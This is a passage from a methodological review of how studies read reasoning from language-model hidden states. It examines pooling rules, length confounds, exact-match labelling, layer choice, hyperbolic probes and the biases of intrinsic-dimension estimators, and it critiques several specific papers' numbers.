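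They then look for the layer where each error leaves the cloud. This *divergence point* is the first layer where the error's deviation exceeds the average among correct solutions by $\alpha$ standard deviations, with $\alpha=2$ in the main experiments. For Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 115 errors on AI2D and 111 on MathVista pass this threshold, out of about 818 and 442 implied by the model's reported accuracies. Most errors therefore never diverge by this definition. Lowering $\alpha$ to 1 raises the counts to 331 and 244. It also moves the most common divergence point on MathVista from layers 24–31 to layers 0–7, so the threshold partly determines where the reasoning appears to go wrong.

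In an appendix, Li and colleagues vary the number of neighbours for Qwen3 4B on GPQA and list the resulting distances for all 36 layers. The column labels for correct solutions and errors seem to be swapped. The listed distances average 37.31 for correct solutions and 29.40 for errors, but the paper's comparison of pooling rules gives the reverse. Li and colleagues also draw opposite conclusions from these numbers. In one passage they conclude that errors lie farther out, and in another, about the effect of using fewer samples, that correct reasoning spreads out while erroneous reasoning collapses into a compact region.

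With the labels restored, the final-layer distances show a regular pattern as the number of neighbours $k$ changes:

| Neighbours $k$ | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distance divided by error distance | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| $(k-1)/k$ | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The final-layer distance is 139.63 for correct solutions and 176.86 for errors, a gap of 27 per cent. One would expect a gap like this if the two groups did not differ and the code counted each correct solution as its own nearest neighbour. A neighbour search returns the point itself, at distance zero, if that point is in the reference cloud and is not excluded. One of the $k$ distances for every correct solution would then be zero, while an error, which is not in the cloud, would have $k$ real distances. If this happened, which only the code can confirm, removing the zero raises the distance for correct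 solutions to about 174.5 and reduces the gap to about 1 per cent.

The same mistake would not explain all of REMA's results. With five neighbours, it produces a ratio of error distance to correct distance of at least 1.25 between identical groups. The ratios on SNLI-VE are all higher than that (1.59 for Llama 3.2 11B, 1.64 for the 90B model, 1.49 for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 1.79 for the 72B model), so some deviation would remain on that task. On GPQA, Qwen3 30B has a ratio of only 1.20, which would mean that its errors lie slightly closer to the correct group than the members of that group do to one another.

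### Does a larger t-statistic identify the better rule?

Li and colleagues justify mean pooling by comparing four rules. These are the results for Qwen3 4B on GPQA, with the ratios calculated from the distances:

| Rule | Error distance | Correct distance | Ratio | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 37.31 | 29.40 | 1.27 | 10.78 |
| Attention-weighted | 48.40 | 39.22 | 1.23 | 10.17 |
| Maximum | 63.63 | 48.99 | 1.30 | 8.61 |
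| Last token | 82.59 | 60.38 | 1.37 | 8.25 |

Mean pooling has the largest t, and Li and colleagues conclude that it is the most prudent choice. But relative to the distances among correct solutions, errors deviate most under last-token pooling, which has the smallest t. The t statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, and the mean has a larger t because its distances vary less from solution to solution. Compared with last-token pooling, averaging shrinks the gap by a factor of 2.8, from 22.2 to 7.9, but shrinks the standard error implied by the reported t by a factor of about 3.7.

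A large t shows that a difference is unlikely to be sampling noise, but not that it concerns reasoning. A rule that measured only text length would also give a large t if correct and incorrect solutions differed in length. The comparison would be even less informative if each correct solution counted as its own neighbour, because all four rules would show a gap even between identical groups, and the rule with the most uniform distances would tend to have the largest t.

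A fairer comparison tests the pooled vectors against something other than the separation the researchers hope to find. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B captions of 1,024 images, had it generate 128 tokens for each, and tested whether captions of similar images had similar pooled states. The mean over all generated tokens matched the similarities between images better than any single token did, and much better than the mean over prompt tokens (alignment scores of 0.410 and 0.184, respectively). On MATH and GPQA, where reference solutions replaced the images, a mixture of the first, middle and final thirds of the text did better than any one third.

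All of these texts have the same length, so length cannot explain the advantage of the mean. But Wang and colleagues also identify averaging as a confounder for their score, based on a test in which they shuffled the captions and images so the pairs no longer matched. Some of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to meaning.

The best rule also depends on the task. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tries to find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. With Qwen3.5-9B, averaging each step's tokens identified the right step 39 per cent of the time on one benchmark, against 29 per cent for the last token. On another benchmark, both rules scored 21 per cent. According to the paper, the last token can do worse because a step's final state "mostly reflects what comes next". *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker,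 2026) used complete texts written in advance. In all three models tested, the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than maximum pooling did. The paper does not report a comparison with the mean.

Pooling can also change the layer at which a difference first appears. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compares ways of representing a passage that performs one reasoning operation. Mean pooling often separates the operations better than a single token does, starting at earlier layers, which the paper attributes to averaging out noise in individual tokens. The layer at which REMA places a divergence point may therefore depend on the pooling rule as well as the threshold.

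### How length can look like distance

Averaging reduces noise more in long solutions than in short ones, and this can produce a deviation on its own. Suppose that every token state, in correct and incorrect solutions alike, varies independently around the same centre with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The mean of $T$ tokens then has variance $\sigma^2/T$ in each dimension, so its typical distance from the centre shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$. If correct solutions have $T_c$ tokens and errors have $T_e$, the expected squared distances between pooled points are

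$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{z}_c-\mathbf{z}_{c'}\rVert^2=\frac{2d\sigma^2}{T_c},\qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{z}_e-\mathbf{z}_c\rVert^2=d\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{T_e}+\frac{1}{T_c}\right).$$

In thousands of dimensions, distances between such points all lie close to their typical value, including the distances to the nearest neighbours. The ratio that REMA would find is therefore about

$$\frac{D_{\text{error}}}{D_{\text{correct}}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{T_c}{T_e}\right)}.$$

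If correct solutions have 400 tokens and errors have 25, the ratio is $\sqrt{8.5}$, or about 2.9. The errors seem to lie far outside the manifold, although the groups differ only in length. If the lengths are swapped, the ratio is about 0.73, and errors appear to lie closer to the correct solutions than the correct solutions lie to one another. Much smaller differences in length can also raise the ratio. It reaches 1.27 when correct solutions are only 2.2 times as long as errors, and 1.59 when they are about four times as long.

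Real token states are not independent, so the effect of averaging depends on how they are correlated. If the correlation fades with distance in the text, averaging still reduces the spread, but more slowly. Suppose neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.9, tokens two apart $0.9^2$, and so on. An average over 400 tokens is then as stable as one over about 22 independent tokens, and an average over 25 tokens as stable as one over about 2. The ratio of 2.9 falls only to 2.4, because the correlation makes both averages less stable by similar amounts.

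A part that all tokens of a solution share has a larger effect, because averaging cannot reduce it. With a shared variance $\beta^2$ in each dimension, as in the earlier example, the ratio becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\beta^2+\sigma^2/T_e+\sigma^2/T_c}{2\beta^2+2\sigma^2/T_c}}.$$

The ratio for 400 and 25 tokens is 1.58 if $\beta^2$ is a hundredth of $\sigma^2$, and 1.09 if it is a tenth. Shrinkage could therefore account for a large part of a measured deviation or almost none, depending on how much of the variance belongs to the problem as a whole. Researchers can estimate this share from their own data by comparing the spread within solutions with the spread between them. States may also drift as the text gets longer, in which case length moves the centre of the pooled points as well as changing their spread.

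Length affects other pooling rules differently. The variance of the last token's state does not shrink as the text grows, though the state may still depend on the token's position. The maximum rises with length. If the values in a dimension are independent and normal, their maximum is about 2 standard deviations above the mean for 25 tokens and about 3 for 400. Maximum pooling would therefore move long solutions away from short ones in every dimension.

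Li and colleagues do not report how long their solutions are, so the size and direction of the length effect in REMA are unknown. Other models offer little guidance, because the relation between length and correctness varies. In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) used token count alone to predict which solutions were wrong. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, where the expected score from guessing is the share of solutions that are wrong. On MATH, token count scored 0.78 for Gemma-3-4B, compared with about 0.51 for guessing. For Phi-4-mini, it scored 0.60, no better than the 0.62 expected from guessing.

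### Correct answers or expected formats?

REMA's conclusions also depend on which solutions count as correct. Li and colleagues require an exact match with the reference answer, and they acknowledge that this may misclassify nearly correct solutions. The reported accuracies suggest a larger problem. Qwen3 4B scores only 22.3 per cent on GSM8K's grade-school problems, and seven of the eight models score higher on GPQA's expert-written science questions than on GSM8K. A multiple-choice answer is easy to match because it is a single letter, but a numerical answer can fail to match because of a unit, a comma or a surrounding sentence.

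Llama 3.2 3B scores 10.3 per cent on GSM8K and 11.6 per cent on MATH in Li and colleagues' study, but 65.2 and 34.1 per cent in Wei and colleagues' study. Wei and colleagues removed punctuation and currency symbols before comparing the numbers, specified the form of the final answer in the prompt, and allowed up to five retries when a solution did not follow it. Some of the gap may come from these prompts and retries, or from their smaller sample of 800 problems. But if the model was about equally capable in both studies, roughly 61 per cent of the GSM8K solutions and about 25 per cent of the MATH solutions that Li and colleagues count as errors reached the right answer.

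The correct cloud would then partly reflect which solutions ended in the expected format. Those solutions could differ from the rest in length and in the tokens around the answer, and REMA's average includes the answer itself. This might create a deviation between two groups of equally well-reasoned solutions. It might also hide a real deviation by placing many correctly reasoned solutions among the errors.

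On GPQA, guessing adds to the uncertainty. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25 per cent right, and Qwen3 4B scores 26.4 per cent. This score may understate what the model knows if many of its answers failed to match. Either way, the solutions labelled correct may be close to a random sample of all its solutions. If so, we would expect no real difference in distance between the groups, and there is none at the final layer once the suspected zero is removed.

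Li and colleagues report a "significant negative correlation" between a model's accuracy on a task and the relative deviation of its errors, and conclude that errors deviate more on harder tasks. But the coefficient they print is positive (0.598), and recalculating it from their 27 combinations of model and task gives the same value. The word "negative" is therefore wrong, and errors deviate more where the model is more accurate. Their proposed explanation, that the manifold is narrower or more sensitive on harder tasks, would explain the opposite pattern. Unreliable labels could explain the observed one, because correct and incorrect solutions are most likely to be mixed up where scores are low. Rescoring the same outputs with normalised answers would show whether the correlation remains.

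## Which layers should be read?

Whichever tokens researchers choose, and however they pool them, they must also decide which layers to read. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the state after layer $\ell$ is a running total,

$$\mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)}=\mathbf{h}_t^{(0)}+\boldsymbol\Delta_t^{(1)}+\dots+\boldsymbol\Delta_t^{(\ell)},$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t^{(0)}$ is the token's *embedding*, a vector that in most current models depends only on the token itself, and $\boldsymbol\Delta_t^{(j)}$ is the update from layer $j$. A state therefore starts as a description of the current word and ends as a forecast of the next one, and abstract content has to appear somewhere in between.

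### From the current word to the next

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) trained small probes at every layer of five open-weight models, each with 32 layers, to detect whether a sentence contained a particular word. Accuracy fell steeply after the first few layers and rose again later, probably because the model was preparing to output a word. Probes for grammar and meaning came close to their best accuracy in the middle layers and mostly stayed near it in later layers.

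*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* moves from ordinary sentences to a task closer to reasoning. It uses sequences that follow the same pattern in two vocabularies with no words in common, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A probe trained on one vocabulary recognised the pattern in the other best in the middle layers, where a probe for the visible word did worse. But both probes read a layer's update $\boldsymbol\Delta$ instead of the state, which is the running total of updates. The visible-word probe's lower accuracy therefore shows only that middle layers add little about the word's identity, which the state may still carry from earlier layers.

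Middle layers also tend to give better summaries of a text. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the states at each layer on 32 tasks of classifying, clustering or ranking texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer did better than the final one, with average gains of 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle. This comparison somewhat favours the intermediate layers, since it sets the best of many against a single final layer. The tasks also concern what a text is about, and the best layer for that may not be the best for tracking a proof.

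### Is the dimension high or low in the middle?

Intrinsic dimension also changes with depth, but researchers disagree about the direction. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) measured it mainly in protein and image models. In the protein models, the TwoNN dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the layers, dropped to between 5 and 7, and rose again at the end. The layers with low dimension held the most semantic information, such as which proteins are distantly related. They therefore proposed choosing a layer without labels by taking the one where the dimension is lowest after the early peak.

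In language models, Cheng and colleagues found that meaning first became readable at the layers where dimension peaks. In four of the five models, the dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 to about layer 20. The peak disappeared when they shuffled the words, so it depends on processing coherent language. It does not depend on reasoning, since it appeared with 20-token extracts from books, web pages and Wikipedia. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, by contrast, reports a dip in the middle layers for text that contains reasoning about grade-school word problems.

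These profiles describe different clouds of points:

| Study | One point is | Dimension in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | The average over a protein or an image | Low, after an early peak |
| Cheng and colleagues | The last token of a text extract | High |
| *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* | One generated token in a solution | Low |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that averaging may explain part of their disagreement with Valeriani and colleagues. The two groups' results on meaning conflict less than their profiles do. Cheng and colleagues' probes reached their best accuracy and then stayed roughly constant in later layers, so a layer after the peak would have worked almost as well. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* pools all tokens from many solutions into one cloud, so a dip could mean that different words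 become more alike in the middle layers, even if the problems remain as distinct as before.

Skean and colleagues also report a dip in the middle layers, in a family of language models called Pythia, but they measured entropy instead of dimension. If $p_i$ is the share of the total squared length of the states that lies along the $i$-th principal direction, the entropy is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

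and $e^S$ acts as a count of the directions in use. Four equal shares give 4, whereas shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. This formula does not subtract the mean or equalise the lengths of the states, so a single token can dominate it. Twenty perpendicular states of equal length give a count of 20. If one of them becomes ten times as long, the count falls to about 2.5, although the other nineteen have not moved. A dip in entropy is therefore weak evidence that the model is compressing a whole text, unless the researchers also check the lengths of individual states.

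### Why layer 12 is not the same place in every model

The five models in Cheng and colleagues' study all have 32 layers and the same width. Layer 12 is inside the peak in four of them but before it in Meta's OPT, where the peak runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. Expressing depth as a fraction does not remove this difference, because layer 12 is three eighths of the way through every model.

A layer's role can also change as a single model trains. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that the first phase of processing takes up fewer layers as training continues. Matched pairs are safer to compare layer by layer because both models have the same number of layers and a common or closely related origin, but reasoning training could still move a function to an earlier or later layer.

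A better way to match layers is to compare what they represent. Cheng and colleagues did this with a measure called *information imbalance*. For each of $N$ texts, find its nearest neighbour at layer $A$ of one model, then find the rank $r_i$ of that neighbour, by distance, at layer $B$ of another:

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

If all nearest neighbours stay the same, every rank is 1 and the measure is $2/N$, which is close to 0. If the two layers are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the measure is about 1. The measure was low between the peak layers of different models, even when their layer numbers differed. Researchers could match layers in this way on a neutral set of texts before comparing how two models reason.

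Papers number layers differently. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) numbers the embedding as layer 0, while Gjølbye and colleagues use 0 for the output of the first layer. The term "last layer" is also ambiguous, because models rescale the final state before predicting a token. For Llama and Qwen models, the widely used Transformers library applies this rescaling to the last entry in its list of hidden states. Researchers who record the last layer's output directly, as Gjølbye and colleagues do, get the state before rescaling. Distances, directness and dimension can differ between the two versions.

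### Policies in use

| Policy | Example | What it assumes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | Anderson | The property is still visible just before the prediction | The next word dominates the geometry |
| Best-scoring layer | Sun and colleagues' best probe scores | One layer shows the property most clearly | The best of many noisy scores is too high |
| All layers | Li and colleagues | The whole profile is meaningful | Some layer may show a difference by chance |
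| Median over fixed depths | Gjølbye and colleagues | The layers broadly agree | Opposite results at different depths disappear |
| Lowest dimension after the peak | Valeriani and colleagues | Low dimension marks the most meaningful layer | The profile depends on the cloud |

The final layer has one advantage for comparing models, since it does the same job in all of them. Anderson compares the last of 32 layers in Llama 3 8B with the last of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B, which avoids having to match the layers in between. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) records every layer but uses the final one to summarise differences between models, perhaps for similar reasons. A difference in the final layer may still reflect how each model prepares its next word, so neither comparison can show that larger or better models organise their reasoning differently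 at other depths.

Reading all layers avoids having to choose, and *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* argues for it because coarse summaries can smooth out patterns confined to a few layers. But reading them all does not make two models comparable. That study compares Qwen3-0.6B, as its reasoning model, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as its non-reasoning one. They differ in family, size and depth as well as training, and any of these could change the pattern across layers. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) notes that all layers of a language model have the same width, which makes comparisons between layers more reliable than in many image models, although the layers still differ in what they do.

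### A result that holds at every depth, and one that does not

Gjølbye and colleagues report the median over five layers, from the first to the last. In a 28-layer model these are layers 0, 6, 13, 20 and 27, and in a 64-layer model they are 0, 15, 31, 47 and 63. They also give the spread behind their main result, the length-corrected correlation between difficulty and directness. For each model they took the lowest, median and highest of the five values, and then the median of each across models:

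| Problems | Models | Lowest layer | Median layer | Highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Reasoning | +0.26 | +0.41 | +0.48 |
| Programming | Instruction-tuned | −0.14 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| Mathematics | Reasoning | −0.12 | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| Mathematics | Instruction-tuned | −0.35 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Boolean satisfiability | Reasoning | −0.30 | +0.27 | +0.49 |
| Boolean satisfiability | Instruction-tuned | +0.10 | +0.23 | +0.33 |

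On programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, the choice of layer hardly matters. The correlation is positive at all five depths in the reasoning models, and their typical lowest value is well above the baselines' highest.

On Boolean satisfiability (logic problems that ask whether a set of conditions can all hold at once), the conclusion depends on which layer is read. The median correlations between difficulty and directness are similar in the two groups of models. Reading only the layers with the highest correlations would suggest a stronger link in reasoning models, while reading only those with the lowest would suggest that the link had reversed. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this spread of 0.79, because five independent estimates of the same correlation from 500 problems would typically span about 0.10. The published summary does not identify which layers give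 the negative values, so they may lie at different depths in different models.

(The baseline median for mathematics is −0.05 here but −0.11 in the paper's main results. Counting a shared baseline model twice may explain the difference. With the value in the table, the gap between the groups in mathematics shrinks from 0.16 to 0.10.)

Agreement across layers is less reassuring than it looks, however. Gjølbye and colleagues list the programming correlations for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each depth:

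| Layer | 0 | 6 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | +0.45 | +0.47 | +0.48 | +0.46 | +0.47 |

Difficulty and directness are already correlated after one layer, when most of the computation has yet to happen and each state still depends largely on its own token. All five layers also process the same text. The correlation might therefore come mostly from the words the model writes on hard problems and persist through the later layers. Calculating directness from the embeddings alone would test this, because embeddings contain no context. If the correlation were still near +0.45, it would be hard to attribute to reasoning inside the model.

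### Hyperbolic probes and the last layer

In other work, a difference between reasoning and instruction-tuned models appears only in layers near the end. The 2026 workshop paper *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* and a longer account by the same author, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, compare probes that use ordinary Euclidean space with probes that use *hyperbolic* space. The area of a circle grows with the square of its radius in Euclidean space but exponentially in hyperbolic space, which leaves room for a tree's branches as they multiply. If a model represents an argument as a tree, hyperbolic distances might describe that representation better.

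The author used 1,000 logic problems from PrOntoQA, each a chain of one to five deductions, with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its counterpart Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes mapped hidden states into five dimensions, either Euclidean or hyperbolic, and learned to predict how far apart two problems were in depth. At the last layer, layer 27, the rank correlations with the true distances were:

| Model | Euclidean probe | Hyperbolic probe |
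|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.488 | 0.967 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.955 | 0.967 |

In the reasoning model, the Euclidean probe scored about 0.97 from layer 8 to layer 21, 0.842 at layer 23 and 0.906 at layer 25 before the final drop. In the instruction-tuned model, it did not degrade at any layer. Someone who read only layer 15 would conclude that both kinds of space work equally well, but someone who read only the last layer would conclude that reasoning training changes the geometry.

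The paper infers that the reasoning model's states fit hyperbolic space better than Euclidean space, but the task cannot show that they form a tree. The chains have no branches, and differences in depth fit on a straight line, which exists in both spaces. The two probes also differ in more than curvature, because mapping states into hyperbolic space requires a nonlinear squashing step. A Euclidean probe with a similar step would show whether the curvature or the squashing explains the better fit.

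The proposed explanation for the failure is compression. The *participation ratio*, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, counts effective directions using the variances $\lambda_i$. In the reasoning model, it falls from 45.5 to 25.8 between layers 25 and 27, but a line needs only one direction. The explanation also includes a loss of directional diversity, yet the accompanying measure of how evenly the states spread over directions rises about twentyfold. The drop at layer 27 may be real, but its cause has not been established.

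In this study, the best choice of tokens depended on the layer. The "thinking tokens" were words such as "Wait", "So" and "Therefore", about 21 per solution. At layer 27 of the reasoning model, the hyperbolic probe scored 0.871 on these tokens, 0.468 on the last token and 0.390 on the average of all tokens. At layers 19, 23 and 25, the thinking tokens did worse than the average of all tokens. The claim that thinking tokens concentrate information about the argument therefore holds only at layer 27, the last layer tested. The same kind of probe scored 0.967 at that layer in the main comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference.

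*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) describes a more direct test that needs no probe. Four hidden states can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split the test adds the distances within the two pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so half the difference between them, divided by the largest distance in the whole set, measures how far the hidden states depart from a tree. The researchers calculate this at every layer of ten models, including R1-distilled ones, but only for prompt tokens, and they caution that the measure does not prove symbolic reasoning.

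The tree-likeness score also needs a baseline at each layer. Points on a line score 0, as do points on a branching tree. Unrelated points in many dimensions score close to 0 because they are all about equally far apart. A few hundred random points spread evenly over 26 dimensions would average about 0.04. A layer could therefore seem more tree-like because its states vary in more directions.

### The best of 32 layers

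Choosing the layer with the best score biases the result if the same problems provide both the choice and the score. Suppose that a probe has learned nothing at any of 32 layers, and a researcher tests it on 200 problems with two equally common labels. Each layer has a true accuracy of 50 per cent and a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}\approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If the errors at different layers are independent, the highest of the 32 scores will be about 2.07 standard errors above the true value on average, so the "best layer" will score about 57 per cent. The chance that at least one layer passes a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level is $1-0.95^{32}$, or 81 per cent.

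Neighbouring layers have similar states, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the bias from choosing the best layer. If the errors of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.9, the average excess would fall from 7.3 points to about 2.3. The bias also grows with the number of layers. If the errors were independent, an 80-layer model would reach about 58.6 per cent and seem to beat the 32-layer model, although neither had learned anything. Other statistics are biased in the same way. For example, the lowest dimension found at any layer will tend to be too low.

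The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of problems and report its score on another. In the example, the chosen layer would average 50 per cent on 200 new problems. If problems are scarce, a researcher can divide them into five parts, choose the layer using four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. All solutions to a problem must stay in the same part. A shuffled-label control must also repeat the layer choice, by recording the best score across all layers for each shuffle.

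When Gjølbye and colleagues probe for difficulty in the generated text, they pick the best of 50 combinations of layer and position. Their shuffled-label control tests each combination separately, so the peak scores may be somewhat too high. But they mainly use these scores to compare the two models in a matched pair. Both models have the same number of layers and go through the same search, so much of the bias should cancel. Their directness results avoid the problem because they fixed the five layers in advance.

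## How much of a dimension estimate comes from the estimator?

After choosing tokens, a pooling rule and a layer, a researcher has a finite set of points in a space of several thousand dimensions. Studies of reasoning often report that such a set has a low intrinsic dimension and take this as a sign of structure. A low estimate is weak evidence by itself, because too few points, a biased estimator or an arbitrary choice of distance can each produce one.

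### A few hundred points in thousands of dimensions

Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, so $n$ points span at most $n-1$ directions, however many coordinates each has. PCA90 therefore cannot exceed $n-1$, as Gjølbye and colleagues note for their paths. A 300-token solution sampled every ten tokens gives 30 states, so its PCA90 is at most 29. If these states were independent noise in 3,584 dimensions, PCA90 would be about 26. For a 3,000-token solution of the same noise, sampled at the same interval, it would be about 250.

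A random walk, in which each state is the previous one plus an independent random step, gives a much lower PCA90. The $k$-th principal direction of a long walk in many dimensions accounts for about $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, so the first six account for 91 per cent and PCA90 is 6 at either length. A random walk can therefore produce a PCA90 of 6, so this value is no evidence that a path through thousands of dimensions lies on a manifold.

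Nearest-neighbour estimators have a different problem in high dimensions, where even the nearest neighbour is far away. If $n$ points fill a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly, the distance from the centre to the nearest point is about $n^{-1/d}$. For 1,500 points, that is 0.03 in two dimensions, 0.48 in ten, 0.69 in twenty and 0.93 in a hundred. Reducing the distance to 0.1 in twenty dimensions would take about $10^{20}$ points.

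The estimators assume constant density out to the farthest neighbour they use. When a point is near the edge of the cloud, part of that neighbourhood is empty, so the number of points within distance $r$ grows more slowly than $r^d$ and the estimate comes out too low. In twenty dimensions, 88 per cent of a ball's volume lies in the outer tenth of its radius, so most points are near the edge. For these reasons, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats its TwoNN values as lower bounds.

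Studies of reasoning report TwoNN estimates of 10 or 20, which are low enough to show that the states do not fill the space evenly. If 1,500 states varied independently and equally in all 3,584 directions, the estimate would be near 300 by a rough calculation. That is less than a tenth of the true dimension but far above the reported values. However, either a ten-dimensional surface or a cloud that varies strongly in a few directions and weakly in hundreds could produce such low values.

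### What the estimators read when the answer is known

Researchers test estimators on synthetic shapes of known dimension. The sphere figures below come from *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025), and those for unevenly sampled shapes come from *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025). "Maximum likelihood" means Levina and Bickel's estimator.

| Test data | True dimension | Points | TwoNN | Maximum likelihood |
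|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 625 | 9.2 | |
| Sphere | 10 | 5,000 | 9.5 | |
| Uneven samples | 5 | 2,000 | 4.9–5.0 | 4.7–5.0 |
| Uneven samples | 10 | 2,000 | 5.9–6.0 | 4.9–5.2 |
| Uneven samples | 20 | 2,000 | 5.7–6.0 | 4.8–5.2 |

On the uneven samples, neither estimator can distinguish ten dimensions from twenty. The samples do contain enough information to separate them, since CA-PCA, another method in the same comparison, gives 9.1 and 10.3 for the two ten-dimensional shapes and 15.8 and 18.3 for the twenty-dimensional ones. Hidden states are unlikely to be evenly spread, so the lower rows probably better reflect how the estimators perform on them.

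Other tests give more favorable results. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) reports that TwoNN is quite reliable up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates higher ones. On a torus, the estimates stay reasonably accurate even near 100 dimensions, perhaps because a torus has no edge. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) proposes a method with much less bias than competing estimators, but still finds significant errors from small samples in high dimensions.

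Estimators can also overestimate dimension, so an estimate is not always a safe lower bound. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), TwoNN severely overestimates the dimension of a set of images whose expected dimension is 10. The choice of estimator can also change how datasets rank. Of four standard image collections, MNIST's handwritten digits have the lowest estimated dimension by maximum likelihood with five neighbours (11) but the highest by TwoNN (15).

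By comparison, how a study averages over points matters little if it uses enough neighbours. Anderson uses ten neighbours, inverts for each point separately and takes the median, which gives an estimate about 4 per cent too high under ideal conditions. With two neighbours the error would be 44 per cent, which is why TwoNN averages the logarithms across points before inverting. Random error is a bigger concern for a single solution. The standard error of TwoNN is about $d/\sqrt{n}$, or 14 per cent of the estimate for a path of 50 sampled states.

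### Can a biased estimate still rank layers?

In tests on balls of known dimension, with 5,000 points each, Schulte and Rügamer (2026, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*) found that estimator bias grows steeply with the true dimension. The bias therefore cannot be the same at layers whose dimensions differ, so they reject the common defence that a constant bias would leave comparisons between layers intact.

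Schulte and Rügamer also give a theoretical argument that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. A function is *Lipschitz* if it stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, and such a function cannot raise the dimension of a set. For example, it can crumple a sheet or flatten it to a line, but it cannot turn it into a solid. Schulte and Rügamer argue that network layers are Lipschitz, so the true dimension can only stay the same or fall with depth. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

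The argument has a gap when applied to language models. Schulte and Rügamer take only the last token's state from each prompt, but each layer computes that state from the previous layer's states for all the earlier tokens as well. If a thousand prompts all end with a full stop, their last-token embeddings are a single point, which one layer of attention spreads into different states. The theorem limits the dimension of whole sequences of states, but last-token states can gain dimension from the rest of the sequence, so some of the early rise may be real.

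In their measurements, the dimension estimates also rise and fall with the entropy of the variance across linear directions. An apparent change in the dimension of a curved surface may therefore be a change in how evenly the variance is spread. This could explain the high-dimensional phase that Cheng and colleagues found in the middle layers.

Schulte and Rügamer also point out that the strict dimension of a language model's states is zero. There are only countably many finite texts, so the possible states are separate points. An estimate can only describe how these points are arranged at the scale of the distances between neighbours, and estimates at different scales may disagree.

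### When the nearest points are the neighbouring tokens

Hidden states from one solution also come in order, and most estimators don't account for that order. Suppose a mower crosses a lawn in strips one metre apart and records its position every ten centimetres. The eighteen nearest points to any position all lie on the same strip, nine ahead and nine behind. An estimator that uses up to eighteen neighbours therefore gives a dimension of about 1, although the mower covers a two-dimensional surface. *Using Curvature to Select the Time Lag for Delay Reconstruction* (2020) describes the limiting case for a related estimator, in which all nearby points are immediate neighbours in time and the estimated dimension is 1.

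TwoNN can greatly overestimate the dimension of a straight path, which is 1, when the steps are nearly equal in length. The two nearest points are usually the previous and the next one, so $\mu$ is the ratio of the longer adjacent step to the shorter. If step lengths vary by about 10 per cent, the mean of $\log\mu$ is about 0.11 and the estimated dimension is 9. If they vary by 30 per cent, the estimated dimension is about 3. The estimate depends only on how even the steps are. The maximum-likelihood estimator with 20 neighbours gives 1.2 for an evenly spaced line, so it is much less vulnerable to this error.

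James Theiler proposed a remedy in 1986 for the *correlation dimension*, which is the power of $\varepsilon$ with which the share of pairs closer than $\varepsilon$ grows. His correction leaves out pairs that are close in time. As *Evidence for chaotic behaviour in pulsar spin-down rates* (2012) explains, only pairs of points more than $w$ positions apart then count:

$$C_w(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } j-i>w \text{ and } \lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert<\varepsilon}{\text{number of pairs with } j-i>w}.$$

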